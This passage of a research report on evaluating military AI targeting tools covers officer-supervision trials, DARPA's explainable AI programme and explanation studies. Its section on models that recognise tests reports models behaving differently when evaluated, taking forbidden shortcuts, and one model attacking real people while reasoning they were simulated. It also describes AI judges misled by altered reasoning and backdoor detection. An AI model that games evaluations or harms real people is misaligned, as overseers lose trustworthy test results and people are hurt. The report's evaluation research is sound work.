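The claim about enforceable limits is probably the closest to practical use. A rule might block the tool from forwarding any target within 500 metres of a listed hospital until a second officer approves it. Testers don't have to predict every plan the agent could make, because the rule applies when the agent acts. However, it protects only the hospitals on the list, so a field hospital that opened last week has no protection until somebody adds it.

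The claim about correct steps is harder to support. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it recommends anything, and few headquarters could spare people to read them all. Developers therefore ask another AI model to grade the log. Richard and colleagues note that in the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, no judge did well on every kind of task. Rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning also changed the verdicts. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence what the agent writes could exploit that. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to explore and sort results but not to certify systems, which seems right for now.

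All ten claims concern specifiability, stability and composability. None says whether the officer can supervise the tool.

### Testing the officer with the tool

Richard and colleagues list human-machine teaming among their eight dimensions but leave supervisability unassessed, because the evidence must come from experiments with people and the test practices they reviewed don't include methods for those. They also argue that nobody can judge whether an officer trusts a tool the right amount without first measuring how well the tool performs. The right amount of trust changes as the tool's behaviour changes.

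This limit is reasonable for one study, but it excludes the safeguard that commanders rely on most. Richard and colleagues call supervisability the largest gap. They conclude that until criteria for it exist, a promise of human oversight is based on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that the operator oversees the system.

The only way to learn a human-machine team's error rate is to test the team, because the tool influences the person's judgement. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs for military command by a committee of the US National Academies, found that an AI system's accuracy directly affects human decisions, so people can't serve as independent judges of its recommendations. For example, if a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and an officer working alone misses 20% of errors, multiplying the two rates gives a team error rate of 2%. That figure is correct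 only if the tool doesn't affect how well the officer spots errors.

The committee also doubted that a team automatically does better than its members. For a team to do better, it said, people must be able to understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. Each of these conditions suggests something to measure in a trial.

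To measure reliance on an AI tool, testers should count separately how often officers accept its correct recommendations and how often they reject its wrong ones. A single approval rate is misleading because, as Richard and colleagues point out, it rises both when the tool improves and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording rejections along with the officers' reasons.

Testers can measure workload by asking officers to rate their mental effort, or by giving them a second task and seeing how much their performance on it drops. They can check understanding by freezing the screen partway through and asking officers what the tool is doing and what it will do next. Testers would need separate experiments to find out whether on-screen explanations reduce workload or improve understanding.

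Intervention time is the time from the first sign of a problem to the last moment when the officer can stop it. In the studies of remote and multi-vehicle supervision that Richard and colleagues review, the time available was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether people took over successfully, and it often mattered more than experience. Testers could therefore shorten this time with each trial until officers begin to miss errors. That would give the commander a usable limit, such as no more than 20 recommendations an hour for each officer.

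The trial has to include cases where the tool fails. Research has found that more automation generally improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when the automation breaks down. If the tool always worked during the trial, the most automated arrangement would look best, and the testers would learn nothing about how that arrangement fails.

These trials are also expensive because they need many failures. Suppose testers want to know whether a new display raises the share of wrong recommendations that officers catch from 60% to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the 5% significance level, they need about 152 wrong recommendations per group if every decision is independent. But decisions by the same officer are correlated. If each officer sees 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and the correlation among those ten decisions is 0.2, the trial needs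 43 officers per group, or 86 in all. A trial with 40 officers in total would probably miss the improvement.

A more accurate tool is harder to test this way. If it is right 99% of the time, each officer has to work through 1,000 recommendations to see ten wrong ones. Testers could plant extra errors, but officers who keep finding mistakes become more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary night, so the trial would overstate how many errors they catch. Researchers could at least measure the size of that effect.

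The National Academies committee listed 57 research objectives, grouped into the next 1–5, 6–10 and 10–15 years. It asked for better measures of trust, mental models and explanation quality, and for new testbeds where people and AI systems could work together. It called the objectives "fundamental prerequisites" to introducing AI safely into critical operations. The first period ends in 2027, and the Maven Smart System is already in wide use.

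### Models that recognise a test

Every method described so far relies on the tool behaving the same way in a trial as in use. Recent AI models often detect that they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the AI company Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models, which includes noticing when they are being tested. But a model can suspect a test and carry on as usual, so awareness alone doesn't show that the results are wrong.

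Anthropic therefore also looked for effects on behaviour. It examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was or even whether it made the model look better or worse. Testers need that information to correct their results.

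In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested more often there. Depending on the model, they mentioned it in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

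Part of the gap seems to come from what the models guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

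In other experiments, however, models misbehaved less when they were aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line to a coding task, telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, the same line reduced the share only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

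Testers therefore can't apply a standard discount to a model's score, because they don't know whether the score is too high or too low. They can still use the scores to compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. For the officer's tool, this suggests a staged trial may help the department choose between two vendors even if the error rate it measures is wrong.

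Testers also can't simply discard the trials in which a model mentions a test, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Monitors often rely on that text, along with the agent's actions, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute. In the technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

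A model can also mistake real events for a test, which is more alarming in a headquarters. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed that nothing was real. This advice is especially relevant to military testers because they rehearse most of what they do in simulations.

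These results come from coding, cyber and safety tests. A model that ranks targets from sensor data might get fewer clues that it is being tested. But the department is building on commercial models, and exercises are full of such clues, including invented country names and tidy data.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI replays real conversations with the users' identities removed, and uses another model to simulate the responses of any software the agent calls. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the situation is a test, and newer models may recognize a test environment that earlier ones did not. OpenAI also monitors models in real use and gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Monitoring avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it may miss rare failures, and it would detect a mistake like the hospital error only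 after it had happened in real use.

A headquarters could do something similar with recorded sensor feeds from past operations, comparing the tool's error rate on staged cases with its rate on real cases that analysts had later checked. This would measure the effect of recognition directly, but it would have to be repeated for new models.

### What research money should buy first

The ranking below depends on how much an answer would change a decision to field the tool and how soon funding could produce that answer. Methods that exist but lack validation come first, because trials could show within a few years whether they work. Problems with no candidate method come second because they need longer-term funding. Methods that are ready to use come last because they need buyers more than further research.

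Methods not yet validated:

1. Trials of officers with tools that change. Measures of reliance, workload and intervention time come mostly from research on steadier kinds of automation. Researchers need to find out how long a result lasts once an agent's memory or model changes, and how planted errors affect officers' behaviour.
2. Ways to carry evidence from one version to the next. This would save more trials than any other advance, since the yearly total of 3,588 assumes that every update wipes out the evidence. It requires a tested rule for how much change in behaviour calls for a new trial.
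3. Tests that predict real use even when the model recognises them. The most useful study would pair staged and real cases for the same military tool.
4. Tests of agents working together, and of the AI judges that grade them. Both need checking against expert reviewers under command conditions, with someone playing an enemy who tries to deceive the judge.

Problems with no candidate method:

5. A standard for adequate supervision. Experiments can measure how much an officer understands and how quickly the officer reacts, but there is no accepted level at which the team passes.
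6. Telling a justified change of priorities from a misreading of the commander's intent. Researchers have proposed several measures of drift, but separating drift from sensible adaptation remains an open problem.
7. A full specification of correct behaviour for open-ended planning. This may never exist, and giving the tool a narrower job is a cheaper answer.

Methods ready to use:

8. Enough repeated trials on a fixed version, from a fixed starting memory, with the results broken down by type of case. The statistics are old, and the main costs are labelled cases and officers' time.
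9. Complete logs of what the agent did, and simple blocks on named actions. A programme can write both into its contract before the vendor delivers anything, which is much easier than adding them afterwards.

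## What did DARPA's explainable AI programme achieve?

Researchers in DARPA's explainable AI programme (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, worked out how to measure whether an explanation helps its user, and they found some explanations that do. They found no method that suits every user and task. DARPA named no military customer for the results in its budget plans for the programme, and there is little public evidence that officers use the results today.

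### The teams, the problems and the cost

DARPA began planning its explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers. It issued the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, in August 2016. DARPA offered contracts and cooperative agreements but no grants, which would have given it less say over the work.

The programme was for people who have to use an AI system, such as the officer with the targeting tool. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions they might ask, including why the system did not do something else and how to correct its errors.

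DARPA set two challenge problems. In the first, on data analytics, an analyst searches a large collection of video and images, and the system flags items and explains why. In the second, on autonomy, an operator sends a simulated drone on a series of missions. The system explains its behaviour afterwards, and the operator decides what to delegate next time. According to the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, these problems paired two important kinds of machine learning with two military needs.

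Eleven teams built explainable systems. Five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. Universities led seven of the eleven. The psychology team was at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. In the first 18 months, each team tested its ideas on a problem it chose. DARPA planned to spend the remaining 30 months comparing the systems on common problems.

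XAI's funding came from a larger DARPA line for information and communications technology, not a program element of its own. DARPA's budget exhibits list each programme in that line separately, so Congress could still follow the money. In the table below, the 2017 figure comes from the February 2018 edition of DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, and the rest come from the 2019 edition. The table includes Assured Autonomy, a programme that grew out of XAI.

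| Fiscal year | XAI, $ million | Assured Autonomy, $ million | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.1 | 0 | Actual |
| 2018 | 17.4 | 15.7 | Actual |
| 2019 | 18.8 | 17.5 | Estimate |
| 2020 | 26.1 | 25.6 | Request |
| Total | 73.4 | 58.8 | |

The $73.4 million total for XAI leaves out fiscal 2021, the programme's last year, so the final cost was probably somewhat higher. That total averages about $18 million a year, roughly twice what the Pentagon's Responsible AI budget line received in 2025.

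### Four ways to explain a model

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. In one version, the researcher hides random patches of a picture, runs the model on each altered copy and records its confidence that the picture shows a fuel lorry. If confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.40 whenever a patch hides the tank, but barely changes when a patch hides the road, the tank gets a bright colour and the road a dull one. The officer could use the map to see whether a model was relying on the car park around the lorry. The map would not explain what it was about the tank that affected the answer.

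For learned textual explanations, the team at the University of California, Berkeley trained a second network to explain the first network's answers in words. People wrote short justifications for the right answers to questions about pictures, and the second network learned to produce similar sentences from a picture and the first network's answer. The weakness is that the second network learns what people find convincing, so it might write "because it has a cylindrical tank" when the first network had responded to the car park.

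Other teams tried to connect the words more closely to the model. Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, looked for individual neurons that respond to things like wheels or handlebars. If those neurons are active, the system can report that it identified a bicycle because the object has two wheels and handlebars. Charles River Analytics, another company, systematically removed such concepts and put them back to see whether the output changed, which tests an explanation better than judging whether it sounds right.

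People can follow the structure of an interpretable model without a second system to explain it. The simplest example is a decision tree, which classifies an object through a series of questions, such as whether a vehicle is longer than eight metres, has a cylindrical tank or is parked beside a pump. The path through those questions explains the result. The University of Texas at Dallas worked with a family of models that includes decision trees, and tested its system on recognizing what people were doing in cooking videos. Users could correct the model and add background knowledge.

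Explaining an agent's actions is different because the reason for an action lies in what the agent expects to happen later. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and its policy is the rule it ends up with for choosing them. Oregon State University's team split the agent's prediction of future reward into types. If an agent in a war game earns points for damaging the enemy and loses points for its own casualties, the value Q of an action a in a situation s is:

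Q(s, a) = Q_damage(s, a) + Q_losses(s, a)

Suppose the agent predicts that attacking in the north will score 60 points for damage and −25 for losses, a total of 35, while attacking in the south will score 40 and −10, a total of 30. It chooses the north because the 20 extra points for damage outweigh the 15 extra points for losses. The operator sees these numbers as bars on a screen. If losses matter twice as much on a particular mission, the totals become 10 for the north and 20 for the south, and the operator can see that the agent is about to attack in the wrong place.

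This explanation comes from the same numbers the agent uses to choose, which is an advantage over a sentence generated by a second network. But the agent's predictions can still be wrong, and somebody has to define the types of reward in advance. A modern AI agent that plans with a language model usually has no predefined reward types.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

The psychology team gave the evaluators a model of how an explanation affects the user. The explanation first changes the user's mental model, their idea of how the system works. A better mental model should then help the user do the task and know when to rely on the system. The researchers measured each step separately because any one of them can fail on its own.

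Researchers in DARPA's explainable AI programme asked users whether explanations were clear and useful, and checked the quality of the explanations against criteria drawn from research in psychology and philosophy. They tested users' mental models of a system by asking them to predict what it would do in new situations. They also measured how well users did the job the system was meant to support and, to assess trust, whether users relied on the system appropriately.

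Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for these experiments: full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and the best ordinary system, which could not explain its decisions.

The fourth condition matters because an explainable model might be less accurate without its explanations. Suppose users get 80% of tasks right with the best ordinary system. With the explainable system, they get 74% right without explanations and 83% with them. The explanations add nine percentage points, but six of those only make up for the weaker model, so a commander who switches systems gains three. A developer who reported only the nine-point gain would mislead the buyer, even though the figure is accurate.

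Turek, who took over from Gunning as the programme's manager, reported in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that about 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked through it alone, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Few of them are likely to have resembled a trained officer who is tired after a night shift. Online studies are a cheap way to discard bad explanations, but a good result in one is only weak evidence that an explanation would work in a military headquarters.

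### What the experiments found

Oregon State's team ran one of the more careful studies, with 124 participants and an agent that played a simple strategy game. One group got no explanations, one got saliency maps, one got the reward bars, and one got both. The researchers tested participants' mental models of the agent by asking them to predict its actions and write a rulebook for how they thought it made decisions.

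Only the group with both kinds of explanation had significantly better mental models than the group with none. But the group with both also found the work much more demanding, and in some situations it predicted the agent's next action worse than any other group. With about 31 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of around 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. It might therefore have missed a small benefit from the maps or the bars alone.

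Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on a model that looks for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, in medical images. Their system explained a diagnosis by showing radiologists a few past images that it selected to teach them how the model decides. The radiologists became better at predicting the model's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition, which shows that they understood the model. It doesn't show whether they treated patients better, and a doctor who can predict the model's answer may still not recognize when it is wrong.

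The most practical result for testers was a tool for finding poisoned models, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. An attacker poisons a model by adding images with a hidden mark and a false label to its training data. The model then behaves normally until the mark appears in an image. The tool generates altered images that push the model towards a wrong answer. If the same odd patch of colour keeps appearing in them, the user cuts it out, pastes it onto other pictures and checks whether the model fails. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors. Explanations may work better here, where the user is an engineer or tester with hours to spare, than in a busy headquarters.

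Turek reports that people across the user studies preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the mental effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases. Some measures changed over time, so a one-hour session might not predict how an officer would use the tool after a month.

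The finding about wrong answers is the most encouraging for the officer, who needs to catch the ten bad recommendations in a hundred. But it also means an average over all cases can hide the benefit.

Berkeley's team found that people trusted a simulated self-driving car more when they could give it advice in words than when it only explained itself. The advice also improved the car's safety. The safety gain matters because trusting a bad tool more leaves an officer worse off.

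### Does explainability cost accuracy?

DARPA planned XAI on the assumption that more accurate models were harder to explain, with deep neural networks at one extreme and decision trees at the other. The agency hoped to give developers better options at every point between them. Its well-known chart of this trade-off was notional rather than plotted from data.

The trade-off was less strict than DARPA had assumed. The clearest numbers come from Guided Zoom, a technique that uses an explanation method to check a model's answers. When a model classifies a bird, Guided Zoom finds the part of the picture that led to the answer and compares it with what the model relied on for that species in training. If the model normally recognizes the species by its beak but this time relied on a branch, Guided Zoom can choose another of the model's leading guesses.

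| Images | Ordinary network, % correct | With Guided Zoom, % correct | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3 | 85.0 | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9 | 88.3 | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5 | 88.9 | 11% |

The gains are modest but useful, and telling similar aircraft apart has obvious military uses. However, nobody reads an explanation in this process. The experiment shows that the techniques used to produce explanations can improve accuracy, but not that a system can give a confused officer a satisfactory explanation without becoming less accurate.

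Looking back in 2021, the programme's managers suggested a more general reason why accuracy and explainability might support each other. Training a model to give reasons as well as answers provides it with more information to learn from. They added that this may not hold in every case. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, and buyers have good reason to ask for proof when a vendor insists that an accurate model can't be explainable.

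### What the programme did not deliver

DARPA's budget exhibits show that it wanted the psychology team to describe how explanations work and also to produce a computational model that would predict how well a given explanation would perform. The managers later acknowledged that this had been too ambitious. A working model would have let developers screen explanations by computer instead of running a new experiment for each kind of explanation, and possibly for each kind of user. The managers also judged that AI systems were a long way from adjusting their explanations to the user, as a doctor does when explaining a diagnosis to a colleague or to a patient.

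The planned comparison on common problems did not happen either. The managers decided early on that they would learn more by letting teams explore different problems. This probably produced more ideas, but a bird classifier, a strategy game and a medical scan have no common score, so nobody could say which explanation method was best.

The change also affected the evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, which in the last year developed a scoring system to judge the quality of each team's study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. The developers still ran the experiments on their own systems. Checking an experiment's design can catch a badly chosen task or a missing control group. But this protects less than having an outsider run the experiment, because a team that wants a good result makes many small choices that no scoring sheet covers.

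### From the laboratory to a headquarters

DARPA planned to end the programme with a software toolkit that others could refine and adopt for military or commercial use. The programme's code, papers and lessons are now on a public website, XAITK. In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) posted a description of the programme, *XAI* (2022), on its own website, so testers at least knew about it.

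Some of the work found users. The Carnegie Mellon tool contributed to TrojAI, a programme on poisoned models at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. Kitware, a software company on Berkeley's team, has adapted the toolkit's saliency software to work with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a set of test tools from the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Turek's presentation lists GE Healthcare and IARPA as partners, but no operational command or weapons programme. The most widely adopted results therefore seem to have gone to testers and other researchers, although DARPA designed the programme for the people who use the systems.

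DARPA's research can reach military use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) credits the agency with contributions to stealth, precision-guided missiles and the internet. But while an air force can order a stealth aircraft, an explanation method has to be built into someone else's software. The office buying that software has to want the method, pay to fit it and pay again when the model changes.

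The budget calendar makes this harder. XAI was scheduled to run until May 2021. An armed service that decided that month to adopt one of the programme's methods could at best have requested the money for fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022. Unless it took the money from something else, it would have waited 17 months, not counting any delay from a continuing resolution. During such a wait, the researchers' contracts end and the people who understand the code move to other projects.

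The exhibits suggest that DARPA prepared less for this with XAI than with some neighbouring programmes. For AIDA, a programme on conflicting intelligence reports, the 2020 plan included working on real data with "transition partners", the organisations expected to adopt the results. For Cora, a cyber programme, DARPA planned to give potential partners early software to try in operational settings. The XAI plans for 2018 to 2020 mention prototypes, test problems and the computational model, but no partner. This evidence is not conclusive, since programmes often look for partners in their final year.

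### The programmes that followed

Assured Autonomy sought ways to show that a system that learns will stay safe, which explanations can't do. In its 2018 exhibit, DARPA noted that existing test methods applied only to systems that do not learn and that operate in well-understood conditions. The agency wanted assurance cases that software could re-evaluate while a system was running, and monitors that would detect when conditions no longer resembled the training data. In the officer's tool, such a monitor might warn the user when the enemy changes its camouflage.

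DARPA has since tried several other approaches. Competency-Aware Machine Learning, announced in 2019, aimed at systems that can judge how well they are likely to do a task and tell their operator. In 2022, DARPA called for proposals for ANSR, a programme to develop systems that combine machine learning with logical reasoning, partly because logical steps are easier to check. ANSR's planned test was closer to real operations than XAI's video games. According to Solar Daily, an autonomous system would map a crowded city, distinguish friendly, hostile and neutral groups, and identify safe corridors. AI Quantified, from 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do.

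EDGE, which DARPA launched in 2021, focuses on the operator's screen. In *Enabling Human Control of Autonomous Partners* (2021), DARPA warned that people who rely on a machine can quickly become overwhelmed when it fails. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Program Aims to Help Autonomous System Operators Understand AI Process* describes the planned product as a set of design tools, including models of how much an operator needs to know about a situation. DARPA was in effect asking for screens that help operators when the machine fails, which is when explanations had helped XAI's participants most.

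Turek's presentation also covers decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as which casualty to treat first. Turek proposed giving the same scenarios to a group of trusted people and to the AI system, then measuring how closely the system's pattern of choices matches the range of theirs. DARPA later pursued this idea in its In the Moment programme. The method could help testers assess judgements such as a commander's priorities, but a system that closely matches the group can also share its mistakes.

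DARPA programmes usually last three to five years, so those from 2018 and 2019 should be over and ANSR should be near its end. The programme announcements describe what DARPA hoped to get and are poor evidence of what it received. Their order shows that, within a year of starting XAI, the agency was paying for assurance as well as explanations. It requested almost as much for Assured Autonomy in 2020 as for XAI.

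### What a funder could do differently

XAI's teams spent four years working mainly on image classifiers and game-playing agents, and the year after the programme ended, attention turned to chatbots. The programme's saliency maps are of limited use for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, but its four experimental conditions and its separate measures of understanding, performance and trust apply to such an agent almost unchanged. A funder could therefore commit money to measurement for several years and award shorter contracts for explanation methods, with each round tested on the models that forces are using at the time.

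Under Pentagon policy, a local ethics board and then a defence office had to review every XAI study with human participants. These reviews could take up much of a shorter contract, such as one lasting a year. A standing group of participants and a study design that the boards have already approved would reduce the delay.

The evaluator should have enough money to run at least one experiment itself. DARPA had good reasons to let its teams choose their own problems, and a single common test would have encouraged them to build for that test. A compromise is to let the teams explore for two years, then have the evaluator test the three or four best methods on one military task with officers the developers have never met. XAI's annual budget could probably have covered such a trial. A hundred officers for a week each is about two person-years, though getting them released from their units may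 be harder than paying for them.

Psychologists need to be involved before developers settle on a design. In XAI, the psychology team was still reviewing the literature while the other eleven teams were building their first prototypes. The programme's managers later found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. A funder could make that mix a condition of the award. One psychologist costs little compared with a team of engineers and can stop them from spending a year on a display that users can't read.

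A customer with money is the hardest of these to arrange. The office that runs the Maven Smart System, for example, could agree at the start to add an explanation method to its software if the method helps officers catch a stated percentage more errors in the evaluator's trial. It would have to set the money aside about two years ahead, before knowing whether the method works, and might have nothing to buy. In return, its staff could choose the task, supply realistic data and lend officers for the trial. The researchers would also learn early if officers had no time to read explanations.

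## Do explanations make human-machine teams perform better?

In most recent experiments, explanations led people to accept more of an AI system's advice but did not make them better at spotting its errors. Explanations may help more when people later find out whether the advice was right, though the evidence for this is only correlational. No published experiment seems to have tested serving officers using a targeting tool with and without explanations.

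### What a useful explanation has to change

Suppose the officer makes a yes-or-no decision on each recommended target. Let p be the tool's accuracy, a the share of its right recommendations that the officer accepts, and r the share of its wrong recommendations that the officer rejects. Then:

Team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations from a tool that is right 90% of the time.

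| Officer | a | r | Team accuracy | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 100 |
| Has no explanations | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 45 | 70 |
| Has explanations that reveal errors | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.915 | 45 | 40 |
| Has explanations that only persuade | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.901 | 9 | 90 |

Without explanations, the officer rejects 45 good recommendations while catching 30 bad ones, which makes the results slightly worse than the tool's alone. With explanations that reveal errors, the officer no longer makes the results worse. Persuasive explanations also raise accuracy, from 0.885 to 0.901, so a vendor who reported only accuracy could sell them as an improvement, even though the officer still accepts 90% of the tool's errors.

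Whether persuasive explanations are an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. Compared with no explanations, they lead users to accept 36 more good recommendations and 20 more bad ones. They therefore do net harm if acting on a wrong recommendation is more than 1.8 times as bad as missing a right one, and it is far worse than that when the recommended target is a hospital.

The officer improves on the tool's accuracy only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than right ones. This requires (1 − p)·r to be greater than p·(1 − a), where p is the tool's accuracy, r is the share of wrong recommendations the officer rejects, and a is the share of right ones the officer accepts. That becomes harder as tools get better. At 99% accuracy, 1,000 recommendations contain ten errors, and an officer who rejects 5% of the right ones discards about 50, which outweighs catching all ten errors.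 The officer may still be worth having if those errors are serious enough, but then the buyer should ask for a higher r instead of looking at overall accuracy.

### What the experiments found

People and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed a 2024 meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier results) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which covered 74 studies on tasks from classifying images to writing code. Teaming tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and to reduce it where the AI was better. Whether the AI explained its output did not account for the differences in results between studies.

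Another meta-analysis, which Mishra, Holstein and colleagues cite, found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that explanations added nothing beyond the AI's answer. Comparing people's performance with and without explanations is a less demanding test than whether a team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone, and it is relevant when a person has to use the AI anyway.

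A preregistered experiment from November 2026 illustrates both terms of the formula. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the system's verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

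With the fullest display, participants accepted more of the correct advice than with the verdict alone (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

The separate verdicts seem to have caused most of the harm. They reduced the share of errors that participants caught from 41.9% to 35.8%, while written explanations reduced it only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be chance. When the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, participants took this as confirmation. But the same model had produced both verdicts, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. A targeting screen that shows "imagery: match" beside "signals: match" could mislead an officer in the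 same way if one model reads both. The experiment included only 16 cars on which the AI was wrong, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The US Army's research laboratory found a similar pattern with explanations written by a language model. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online to predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a given income. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, and the rest also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The more persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell good predictions from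 bad, but this analysis was exploratory.

Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After they also read its explanation, they got 48.8% right but felt more confident. Judging from the published statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

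The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people dropped their own answer for the AI's. With written explanations, people new to AI switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience switched in 51.1% of cases when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. With bar charts, however, the experienced group switched more often to wrong advice (59.0%) than to right advice (53.0%). A display that helps one group of officers may mislead another, and a developer can only find out by testing it on both.

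### When explanations help

Explanations seem to help when they contain a clue that something is wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites another in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise that the AI was unreliable. DARPA's user studies also found that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. But in the used-car experiment, participants who could see that the photographs and specifications conflicted caught no more errors than those who could not, though nobody had told them what the conflict meant.

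An officer may get more from the underlying evidence than from the tool's explanation of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. The correlations were small, and sceptical people may be more likely to check the evidence. Still, a picture of the building can show the officer that the tool is wrong, which a paragraph about how the tool reached its conclusion often can't do.

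Explanations that make people more likely to accept an AI's advice can be useful, because people also reject good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance. If a unit ignores a reliable warning of incoming drones, a persuasive explanation could save lives. But it would be the wrong thing to buy for a unit that already approves almost everything the AI recommends.

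### Learning whether the advice was right

Most of these studies may underestimate what people can learn. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study in the meta-analysis gave participants one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

Teams did better in studies that gave people both explanations and feedback. Berger and colleagues compared each team with the better of the human and the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. One plausible reason is that an explanation gives people something to learn from. An officer who learns that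 ten recommendations citing night-time lorry traffic were all wrong might start to distrust that reason.

None of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. The army laboratory's experiment also gives some reason to doubt this theory, because its participants learned the right answer after each of their 20 test trials and explanations still did not improve their accuracy, although 20 trials may have been too few.

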